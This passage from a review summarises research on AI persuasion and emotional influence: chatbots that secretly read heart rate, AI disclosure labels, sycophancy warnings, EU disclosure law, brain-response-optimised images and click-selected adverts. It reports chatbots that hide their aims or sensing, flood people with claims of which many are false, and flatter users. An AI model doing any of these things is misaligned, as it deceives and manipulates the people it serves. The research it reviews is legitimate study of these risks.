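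### A chatbot that reads the body

A chatbot might use emotion more effectively if it could tell how its arguments were affecting someone. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil width. Each person held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention what it was doing. Participants learned only after the second conversation that the chatbot could use these measurements.

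While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adaptive chatbot's position than towards the ordinary one's, on a seven-point scale. Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive chatbot, compared with 12 of 46 with the ordinary one.

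The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot found people's emotional weak points. The ordinary chatbot lacked both the measurements and the instruction to adapt its tone, so either could have made the difference. A preliminary test suggests that the combination matters, at least for style. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 cases when the model had both, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the data. These results don't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. Giving it the same instruction with another person's measurements would be a simple way to test that.

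Participants reported no clear difference in valence or arousal between the two chatbots. But the adaptive chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and it may have persuaded people by sounding more confident.

After people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbots as less persuasive, and the gap between the chatbots' ratings shrank to 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed to these changes. One participant said that even after being told, they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals. The study had only 24 participants, all recruited through a university, so the results justify a larger experiment but don't yet show that secret sensing gives chatbots much persuasive power.

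### Actions and lasting effects

A change of opinion on a survey does not necessarily lead to action. In their two petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well each version of the chatbot changed opinions with how well it got people to sign with their real names and email addresses. They found almost no relationship between the two (r = 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). How much people said they had learned was closely related to changes in opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not to signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

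One reason is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from those who did. A supporter who hasn't signed may need only a reminder, a plan or a nudge, rather than a list of facts.

The fourth expert experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which is still information, but about the effect of donating rather than the issue in general.

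Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms in the questionnaire, including arousing emotion, but the largest gaps were for helping them plan and drawing them into a commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who feel convinced may rate everything highly. Wei and colleagues summarise experiments in which varying a chatbot's emotional language in conversations about charity changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

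Giving away part of a £1 windfall or signing a petition is a small commitment. All these participants were also paid to take part, whereas someone browsing at home may close a political chatbot after one reply.

Most of the effect on opinions also fades. In the *Levers* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the expert study were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave clearly more than others.

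A remaining shift of 2 points could still decide a close vote if it affected enough people. These experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

### Volume, emotion and manipulation

The evidence suggests that AI changes opinions more through the amount of information it gives than through emotional intensity. In two large sets of experiments, AI was most persuasive when instructed to use facts, and it lost its advantage over experts when it could write no more than they did. The evidence on changing people's actions is less clear, because very different strategies all worked and the emotional one was not notably more effective.

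A checkable claim, such as the number of children living in poverty, may also make a reader sad or angry. The large experiments counted claims but did not record skin conductance or pupil width, so emotion might explain some of the effect of a conversation dense with claims.

In one respect, claim density resembles the gull chick's painted rod more closely than AI poems or stories do. In ordinary conversation, someone who can offer many reasons for a position has often thought about it carefully, so people may have learned to treat the number of reasons as a sign of a strong case. A chatbot can offer far more reasons than any human partner. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider other explanations. Each claim might be slightly persuasive on its own, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.

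The explanations have different implications for manipulation. If people weigh each claim and the claims are true, a long list gives them reasons rather than manipulating them. If they respond to the length of the list, the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut. False claims make this worse. In the *Levers* study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims in perhaps ten minutes, compared with about one in the average conversation.

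People seem to be bad at noticing false claims. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated as true ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Selecting replies only for their effect on opinions would therefore not remove the false ones.

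Such a conversation can manipulate people without frightening or flattering them. It gives them more to read than they can check, while leaving them with the impression that they are weighing evidence. A reader watching for angry or sentimental language would see nothing wrong with it.

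## What changes when people are told that AI made it

Outside the laboratory, people often know or suspect that AI made what they are looking at. To measure the effect of labeling work as AI-made, researchers show everyone the same work and change only what they say about its maker. The results matter for regulation because European law now requires disclosure of some AI output, and disclosure protects people from harmful influence only if it weakens that influence.

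### Photographs of models in underwear

*Real is the new sexy* (Marini, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. The researchers gathered 60 photographs of men and 60 of women, all in underwear or swimwear and, as far as they knew, of real people. Participants chose which sex to look at. The researchers analysed only those who chose the opposite sex, because too few chose their own.

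In the first experiment, 57 people were told that some of the 60 pictures they saw were AI-generated. In one round they rated how much each picture aroused them, and in another how real they thought it was, both on six-point scales. People were more aroused by pictures they thought were more likely to be real (d = 0.34). This doesn't show which judgement came first, since an arousing picture may seem more real.

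The second experiment tested that by telling 108 new participants that 30 of the photographs were the work of professional photographers and that the other 30 showed AI-generated bodies that belonged to nobody. The team varied which photographs received which description. The same photographs were more arousing when people believed they were real (d = 0.43).

The difference was small, at about 0.2 points. Men's arousal ratings averaged 3.33 for pictures labelled "real" and 3.09 for those labelled "AI", and women's averaged 2.17 and 1.96. (A table in the paper gives these figures the other way round, which contradicts its text and is probably a mistake.) People who believed that a body was artificial therefore still reported most of the arousal. The choice of photograph mattered more than the label, since the photographs' average ratings in the first experiment had a standard deviation of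 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The instructions also said that the researchers wanted to know whether AI pictures could arouse anyone, so some participants may have given the answer they thought they should. Marini and colleagues did not measure bodily responses, but they cite earlier experiments in which unpleasant pictures produced weaker brain responses when people believed the pictures were fictional. Those experiments did not involve AI, so people may be responding to unreality in general rather than to AI in particular.

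### Paintings, writing, songs and sympathy

In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) showed 119 people 28 pictures in various artistic styles, randomly labelling half "human" and half "AI". The AI label lowered ratings on all eight scales, especially price and skill, although more than 70 per cent of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart. In a second experiment, 415 people were each shown pictures with only AI labels, with no labels, or with a notice that the set was mixed. The AI label still lowered ratings for price and skill, but many other differences, such as in complexity and colour, disappeared.

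Part of the gap in the first experiment may therefore come from people seeing both labels together. Horton and colleagues later found that people rated a painting labelled as human-made more highly after seeing one labelled as AI-made than after seeing another labelled as human-made. The contrast can raise ratings of work labelled as human-made as well as lower ratings of work labelled as AI-made.

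In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) report two experiments with texts from ChatGPT. Each participant read one text and was told that either ChatGPT or a human had written it. The ChatGPT label made no clear difference to ratings of stories about subjects such as the moon landing, but it lowered ratings of poems about regret, memory and impermanence. It did so mainly when the poems were in the first person rather than in almost identical third-person versions. This difference in the label's effect was statistically clear only for enjoyment, and the researchers did not ask readers what they felt.

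In *Moral echoes*, a music experiment from October 2026, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues had 400 people listen to three songs by human composers, with Norwegian lyrics that the listeners could not understand. Half read that human musicians had made the songs, and half that AI models had. The descriptions also varied in morality. In one, a folk-pop singer had bullied young artists who wanted the singer's guidance.

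Listeners felt 5.4 points less moved, on a 100-point scale, when the creator was described as immoral than when the description was neutral. With neutral descriptions, ratings were 4.3 points lower with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a drop of 10.4 points to a rise of 1.8, so the label may matter as much as the immorality did. Each person heard about both good and bad creators, but those creators were either all human or all AI, which made the experiment better at detecting an effect of morality than an effect of the AI label. Fleckenstein and colleagues add that some listeners may have been judging the people who built the AI.

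The most extensive evidence concerns empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their emotional experiences. When people thought a human rather than an AI had written the reply, they found it more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. Even suspecting that the supposed human had used AI reduced the empathy they perceived.

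Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these studies with a newer model. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute while they were told that either the AI or another participant was replying, and then rated the reply. Among the 272 people in the analysis, the average empathy rating was 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label (d = 0.47).

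The table shows how the AI label changed responses in these experiments. A negative d means a weaker response.

| Work | People | Labels each person saw | Response | Effect of the AI label (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Marini and colleagues) | 108 | Both | Sexual arousal | −0.43 |
| Pictures (Horton and colleagues) | 119 | Both | Seems expensive | −0.57 |
| Pictures (Horton and colleagues) | 119 | Both | Seems emotional | −0.27 |
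| Stories (Raj and colleagues) | 1,383 | One | Enjoyment | No clear difference |
| Poems (Raj and colleagues) | 1,342 | One | Enjoyment | −0.14 |
| Songs (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 400 | One | Feeling moved | No clear difference |
| Sympathetic replies (Rubin and colleagues, first study) | 725 | One | Perceived empathy | −0.34 |

The values for Horton's pictures look large compared with the others partly because they come from the same kind of calculation as Grassini and Koivisto's figure for AI art.

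Labelling AI work can remove an advantage it has when people don't know its origin. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, concludes that people rate AI's sympathetic messages above human ones, but rate a message lower when they think AI wrote it. In one experiment described by *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the two did equally well when both were correctly labelled. The preference for unlabelled AI art might also shrink if the art were labelled. In the MIT music study, a correct label reduced the preference for the calming AI piece.

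### Why the label matters

Labelling work as AI-made had little effect on responses to stories, and Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study in which the label lowered ratings of classical music but not of electronic music. A general bias against machines, the simplest explanation for the label's effects, would lower responses to every kind of work. Participants' attitudes to AI also did not clearly change Marini's results for photographs or Horton's for pictures.

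People may instead value the effort behind a work. In another of Horton's experiments, 789 people thought a painting had taken less time, was less creative and worth less money when it carried an AI label. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which readers thought writers labelled as AI users were less hard-working, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. Perceived effort explains the price of a painting better than it explains sexual arousal, which hardly depends on how long a photograph took to make.

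Authenticity explains the photographs better. Marini and colleagues suggest that a real person is more arousing because the viewer could in principle meet them. A personal message is also evidence about its sender, and an apology written by software is weaker evidence that the sender is sorry. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted.

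People may also respond to the intention they see in a work. A first-person poem about regret invites readers to imagine someone who regrets something, and readers who learn that ChatGPT wrote it no longer have such a person to imagine. The results for sympathy fit this account, since people seem more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, and in Zhao's replication it made no clear difference to how well people felt the writer understood them.

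Yet people can feel something when they look at a picture that has no intention behind it. *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human- and AI-made art* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which 48 people looked at small black-and-white grids. Artists had designed some of the grids, and a computer had filled the rest at random. Participants reported an emotion for 77 per cent of the pictures and often saw an emotional intention in the random ones. They reported emotions more often when a picture was labelled "human", but those emotions were no stronger overall.

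Suspicion also depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust in the host only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If that result holds, the penalty could shrink where readers assume that everyone uses AI.

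### Labels and persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (plausible range −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the label believed it.

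This test somewhat favoured the AI, because the label called the model an expert and the messages relied on evidence. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label might weaken personal or human-sounding appeals more. Older participants were less persuaded by messages labelled as coming from an AI than by those labelled as coming from a human.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a live chatbot with 1,500 British adults across 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued from facts and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card and banner plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

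Opinions moved by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with one. Telling people about the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not clearly angrier. The design can't show which part of the extra information mattered. Being told that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its purpose might make anyone wary.

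The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98 and 99 per cent of participants in every group said they had talked to one, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people learn from a label that a chatbot they took for a person is an AI. Even then, a label might not help much, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was human or AI.

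### Warnings about flattery

A label can also describe how a system behaves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. The banner carried no message, identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement could harm relationships and well-being.

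The AI banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (d = 0.11 to 0.18), but did not clearly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The warnings also did not make people feel less understood and cared for.

The paper's title makes the contrast sound sharper than it is. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a d of 0.08 or 0.09, not much less than some of the changes in trust. The plausible range extends to about 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. But the flattery kept most of its appeal despite the warnings, so changing the chatbot's behaviour is a more direct remedy.

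### Disclosure as protection

The evidence suggests that labels help most when a response depends on believing that someone is real. From a correct label on a fake intimate photograph, an invented disaster victim or a sympathetic stranger, people learn that the person they were responding to does not exist. Labels help much less against a chatbot that overwhelms people with claims, because the claims seem just as convincing when people know they came from a machine.

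This contrast is still tentative. The label's effects on feeling are mostly modest, and some of the largest come from experiments in which people saw both labels. The persuasion experiments used factual arguments and showed each person only one label. A fairer comparison would label the same emotional plea as AI-made or human-made, then measure what people feel and whether they donate.

Labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more sceptical of true claims beside those images, and more willing to believe false claims beside human-made images. It also cites 13 experiments in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

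In the European Union, keeping quiet is now often illegal. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith outlines its four main duties:

- Companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. A commercial chatbot that secretly read its users' heart rate and pupils to infer their emotions, as in the virtual-reality experiment, would probably break this rule.
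- Those who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was involved.

Generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). All four duties are therefore now in force, although content from before 2 August needs no label. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

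These duties only partly fit the psychological evidence. The disclosure rule for deepfakes covers images that people may take for real, and labeling those images has a good chance of weakening the response. But the rule usually doesn't cover a love song or a poem, and a mark that only software can detect won't affect what people feel unless an app or website displays it.

Article 50 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI, but not what it is meant to achieve. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing that the chatbot was AI made no difference, while disclosing its aim halved the effect. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending this approach to chatbots, which the regulation does not cover. Such a rule would need audits, because a campaign willing to hide its aims in a chatbot's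 instructions could also lie about them on the label.

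## Images generated to maximise a brain response

Some neuroscientists use image generators to find the pictures that make a chosen part of the brain respond most strongly. They mainly want to learn what that part detects, but the method is also a direct way to build a superstimulus, because it optimises the response itself. A computer can find which features to exaggerate by trial and error, whereas Tinbergen had to guess when he made his models.

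### How the search works

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe a system called XDream, which repeats three steps:

1. An image generator turns a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a picture.
2. A neuron, or a computer model of one, responds to the picture, and the strength of the response becomes the picture's score.
3. A search program keeps the codes with the highest scores, then mixes and slightly alters them to make the next set of codes.

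The search program needs only the scores, so it works even on a brain whose wiring nobody has mapped.

Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on image-recognition networks, which are programs made of many simple units that respond to different features. For one unit, XDream generated 10,000 pictures over 500 rounds. The best picture in the last round produced a response of 72.42, which is 1.79 times the unit's strongest response (40.55) to any of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection. XDream tried far fewer pictures than ImageNet contains, so its advantage didn't come from having more attempts. Xiao and Kreiman call a generated picture a "super stimulus" if it produces a stronger response than any ImageNet photograph, and they found one for the vast majority of the units they tested.

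A superstimulus in this sense doesn't have to show a realistic object. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the photograph that produced the strongest response showed a loudspeaker, while the optimised picture had only some loudspeaker-like features.

### Neurons in monkeys

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream on living neurons. They recorded from electrodes in six macaque monkeys, placed in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Each monkey looked at a fixed point while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The first 40 pictures were random grey textures. After each round, the program kept the ten codes whose pictures had produced the strongest responses and made 30 new ones, for up to 250 rounds.

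The synthetic pictures came to evoke stronger responses in almost all of the 46 experiments. Ponce and colleagues then compared the strongest response to a synthetic picture with the strongest response to a natural one. The response to the synthetic picture was clearly stronger in 24 experiments, and the response to the natural picture was clearly stronger in 1. There was no clear difference in the other 21.

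Part of this advantage could be luck, since firing rates vary from moment to moment and each round gave the synthetic pictures 30 new chances of a high reading. To check this for one neuron, the team measured its responses again two days later, using 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic picture from each round. Pictures from later rounds still produced stronger responses than those from earlier ones, so the improvement across rounds was real. The natural images that this neuron responded to most strongly included the heads and torsos of monkeys. Its synthetic pictures showed a brown shape topped by a smaller, rounder one with dark spots.

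Experience may also shape what a neuron responds to. At one recording site, the strongest responses were to photographs of a person in a protective mask and gown who cared for the animals every day. These photographs drew only four more spikes per second than the synthetic pictures, which looked a little like that person.

These results meet two of the tests for a superstimulus. The few neurons recorded often responded more strongly to the generated images than to natural ones, and the monkeys had no beliefs about who had made the pictures. But the experiment did not test whether the monkeys liked the pictures, feared them or wanted to keep looking.

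### Encoding models and their errors

Recording from a neuron during every round is slow, and surgeons rarely implant electrodes in people. Many researchers therefore use an encoding model, which learns from past recordings to predict how a brain will respond to new pictures. They can then score any number of pictures during the search without making new recordings.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an image-recognition network to design pictures that would activate particular neurons in monkeys. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they first matched neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, to units in the network. The pictures made the neurons about 40 per cent more active than natural images like those used to train the network did. For most of the neurons tested, the team could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase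 in its neighbours.

The optimised images worked even though the model was much less reliable at predicting responses to them. Its accuracy was nearly 90 per cent for natural images but only about 54 per cent for synthetic ones. An optimised image is by design unlike the images the model learned from, so the model's prediction for it is especially likely to be wrong.

The model's errors also tend to exaggerate the predicted response to the chosen picture. Suppose that 1,000 pictures would all produce a true response of 1, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest prediction will typically be about 1.65, although the true response to that picture is still 1. A search that changes each picture to raise the prediction can exaggerate more, because it may keep adding details for which the model predicts too high a response.

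In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) designed still pictures for seven brain areas using TRIBE v2, an encoding model from Meta that predicts activity across the human cortex. They scored each picture by its average predicted response in the chosen area, minus both the average in the rest of the cortex and a small penalty for fine-grained noise. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

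The best optimised picture for this area had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. The predicted response was 0.039 for a drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. Nobody showed these pictures to a person in a scanner. The comparison also used only one photograph, and another might have scored much higher.

Bladon and Bent call the pictures "adversarial", meaning that they may exploit quirks of the model. A colour version scored 0.343, partly because a fine pink and teal texture covered a recognisable face. The highest-scoring pictures were not always the most face-like. The experiment is good evidence that TRIBE v2 has learned to associate this area with faces, which is what Bladon and Bent wanted to find out, but it isn't evidence that any picture excites a human brain four times as much as a face does.

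### Measured responses in people

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, scanned people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Their encoding models came from eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs in a scanner. The team used the models' averaged predictions to design 40 pictures for each of three brain areas, which respond to faces, bodies and written words respectively. They also used them to pick the 40 best photographs for each area from a collection of 72,000. Six new people then saw all the pictures.

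Both the designed pictures and the chosen photographs produced more activity than pictures predicted to produce an average response. The designed pictures produced no more activity than the photographs in the face and body areas, and less in the word area. Gu and colleagues attribute the word-area result to their generator, which couldn't produce readable text. Among neighbouring areas they had not targeted, the designed pictures produced more activity in two, one for faces and one for bodies, and the photographs produced more in two others.

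This comparison is fairer than most because the same model chose the best images of both kinds. It suggests much of the benefit comes from selecting images well, whether or not a computer generated them. The method also worked better in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately, so better models might give generated images a larger advantage.

In a second session, Gu and colleagues used each person's earlier scans to tailor face pictures to them. The tailored pictures did not clearly increase activity in the area they targeted. In three later stages of face processing, people responded more to pictures designed for them than to pictures designed for someone else, but the differences were small (0.11 to 0.18 on a standardised scale). Choosing photographs to suit each person did not produce a similar increase.

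*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also reports measured responses. In four of five areas, pictures designed for an area produced more activity there than pictures designed for other areas. The difference was statistically clear in three areas for one participant and in only one area for another. This shows that researchers can target a particular area, but an ordinary photograph of a face would also activate the face area more than one of a landscape would.

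A newer system, *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), gradually changes an existing picture, using one encoding model to guide the changes and a second to check the results. For most people and visual areas, the second model predicted stronger responses to the new pictures than to the best photographs, but these were again only predictions. The second model is a useful check, but both models learned from the same people's scans and may share some errors. The team also used the second model to choose the best pictures, which can inflate its predictions.

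The table compares the main results for visual responses.

| Study | Target | Response | Compared with | Result for optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Kreiman | One artificial unit | Computed exactly | Best of 1.4 million photographs | 1.79 times as strong |
| Ponce and colleagues | Neurons in monkeys | Measured | Best natural image shown | Stronger in 24 of 46 experiments, weaker in 1 |
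| Bashivan and colleagues | Neurons in monkeys | Measured | Natural images like those used in training | About 40% stronger |
| Bladon and Bent | Human face area | Predicted | One photograph | About 4 times as strong |
| Chen and colleagues (NeuroVolve) | Six human visual areas | Predicted | Photographs with the highest predictions | Stronger for most people and areas |
| Gu and colleagues | Human face, body and word areas | Measured | Photographs with the highest predictions | No clear difference for faces and bodies, weaker for words |

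The large advantages come from artificial units, small numbers of neurons and predicted responses. This may be partly because fMRI combines the activity of many neurons, and a picture that is ideal for activating one may have little effect on the others. Gu and colleagues add that researchers in the monkey experiments could adjust pictures while recording, whereas Gu's team had to design every picture before the scan.

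### From visual areas to emotion

A visual area can respond strongly to an image without the viewer feeling a strong emotion. The word area, for example, responds to road signs, which few people react to emotionally. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a visual neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These have no obvious emotional meaning in common, so the neuron is probably responding to a visual detail they share.

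The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is a more relevant target because it is central to emotion. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) built encoding models from brain scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They used the models to generate pictures that maximised the predicted response of the amygdala or of one of its parts. They tested these pictures only on the models, whose predictions were better than chance but weak. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was about 0.05 in the amygdala, compared with 0.22 in the early visual cortex.

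*NeuroVolve* measured the amygdala's response. The researchers took 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero and made two versions of each, one to raise the prediction and one to lower it. For comparison, they selected the 65 photographs with the highest predictions and the 65 with the lowest from a collection of 72,000. Most of the pictures designed to raise the response showed faces with strong expressions, such as wide smiles with visible teeth, while those designed to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles.

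Six new people saw all 325 pictures twice in a scanner. The pictures designed to raise amygdala activity produced more of it than the photographs they were made from (p < 0.001), but did not clearly differ from the best photographs (p = 0.87). The pictures designed to lower activity did not clearly do so (p = 0.088), although the photographs chosen to lower it did.

This is the best evidence here that a computer can design pictures to activate an emotion-related part of the human brain. It doesn't show a superstimulus, since an ordinary photograph could do the same. The photographs came from a general collection of everyday scenes, so the generated pictures might have had more trouble matching photographs from the standard libraries of emotional images.

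The result also doesn't show what people felt. Participants had to watch a central dot and press a button when a picture repeated, a task that doesn't measure mood. The amygdala responds to many kinds of important event, including threats and rewards, so more activity could accompany fear, pleasure or just interest in a face. A stronger experiment would include ratings of valence and arousal and a measure such as skin conductance.

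### Optimising what people say they feel

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to optimising a feeling. The system searches for pictures that produce a chosen pattern of brain activity, rather than the strongest possible response. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Most of the tests used EEG predicted by models rather than recorded from people.

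The team also ran a live experiment with ten people. Each person memorised a target picture and then looked at others, while the system used their EEG to choose or generate the next ones. Participants rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target over ten rounds. The researchers excluded four of the ten people from their analysis of how well the EEG scores matched these ratings because their recordings were poor. They do not give a numerical standard for excluding them.

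A separate task with the same system aimed to make people feel better, using their own ratings instead of EEG. Participants looked at each picture for two seconds and rated their feelings from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The starting pool had 127 pictures, mostly from existing libraries of emotional pictures. Over ten rounds, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

This is direct evidence that a feedback loop can shift reported feelings within a short session. However, ratings would also rise if the system just stopped showing unpleasant pictures, and people who knew the study's goals may have rated later pictures more generously. To qualify as superstimuli, the final pictures would have to be rated higher than the most pleasant photographs in the original pool.

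Many of these researchers hope to treat illness. Bashivan suggested that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion could help to relieve mood disorders, and *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli* describes a similar long-term aim for computer-altered images. The method works with any score, so people could use it to search for pictures that reliably calm patients, but also for pictures that frighten people or hold their attention.

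For now, brain scanning is impractical for mass manipulation. Gu and colleagues needed a long scan of each person before they could tailor images to them, and gained little from it. The rating task in *MindPilot*, however, needed only a person's response to each picture, without a scanner or electrodes. A company can collect a cruder version of that response by counting clicks.

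## Adverts and social media posts selected for clicks

A company learns far less from a click than from a brain scan, but clicks cost almost nothing to collect. Advertisers and social media platforms count them for every item they show.

### The arithmetic of selection

If the emotional pull of a product's adverts follows a bell curve, the strongest of 10 adverts will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the strongest of 100 about 2.51, and the strongest of 1,000 about 3.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of adverts adds less than the one before.

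Advertisers can't observe an advert's emotional pull directly, so they judge by clicks, which also depend on curiosity, price and luck. If clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with pull, the most clicked of 100 adverts will on average have a pull about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, half the 2.5 expected if advertisers could select for pull directly.

AI's ability to make many adverts quickly matters even if its average advert is no stronger than the average human one. Suppose that a designer has time to make five adverts while a generator makes 1,000 with the same average pull and spread. If the advertiser picks the most-clicked advert from each set, the designer's will have an expected pull 0.58 standard deviations above the mean and the generator's 1.62, only because the generator made more adverts.

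The standard deviation here measures how much the adverts differ from one another. If the 1,000 adverts are nearly identical, the advertiser gains little by choosing among them. The advertiser also needs a large audience. An advert with a click rate of 1 per cent will get about 10 clicks from 1,000 views, but the count will often be three or more higher or lower by chance. Even this rough a test of 1,000 adverts takes a million views, which a platform can supply more easily than a small shop can buy.

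Selecting adverts for clicks also increases any other trait that attracts clicks. If clicks correlate at 0.3 with exaggerated claims, the most clicked of 100 adverts will be about 0.75 standard deviations more exaggerated than average, even if nobody wanted exaggeration.

### AI adverts compared with human ones

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 Americans adverts for a phone called Xphone. The adverts came in four pairs, each with one AI advert and one human advert built on the same principle of persuasion. Each person saw one pair and chose the advert they preferred, without knowing that AI had made one of them.

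| Principle | Preferred the AI advert | Preferred the human advert |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Consensus (popularity) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Cognition (rational arguments) | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Scarcity (limited availability) | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| All four | 59.1% | 40.9% |

The AI adverts led by 18.2 percentage points overall but had no clear advantage in the scarcity pair. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that "limited time only" reminds people that someone is selling to them, so they resist even a good advert. But the study tested only one pair of adverts for each principle, so the cause could be something peculiar to those two adverts. In the scarcity pair, 69 per cent of people mistook the human advert for the AI one.

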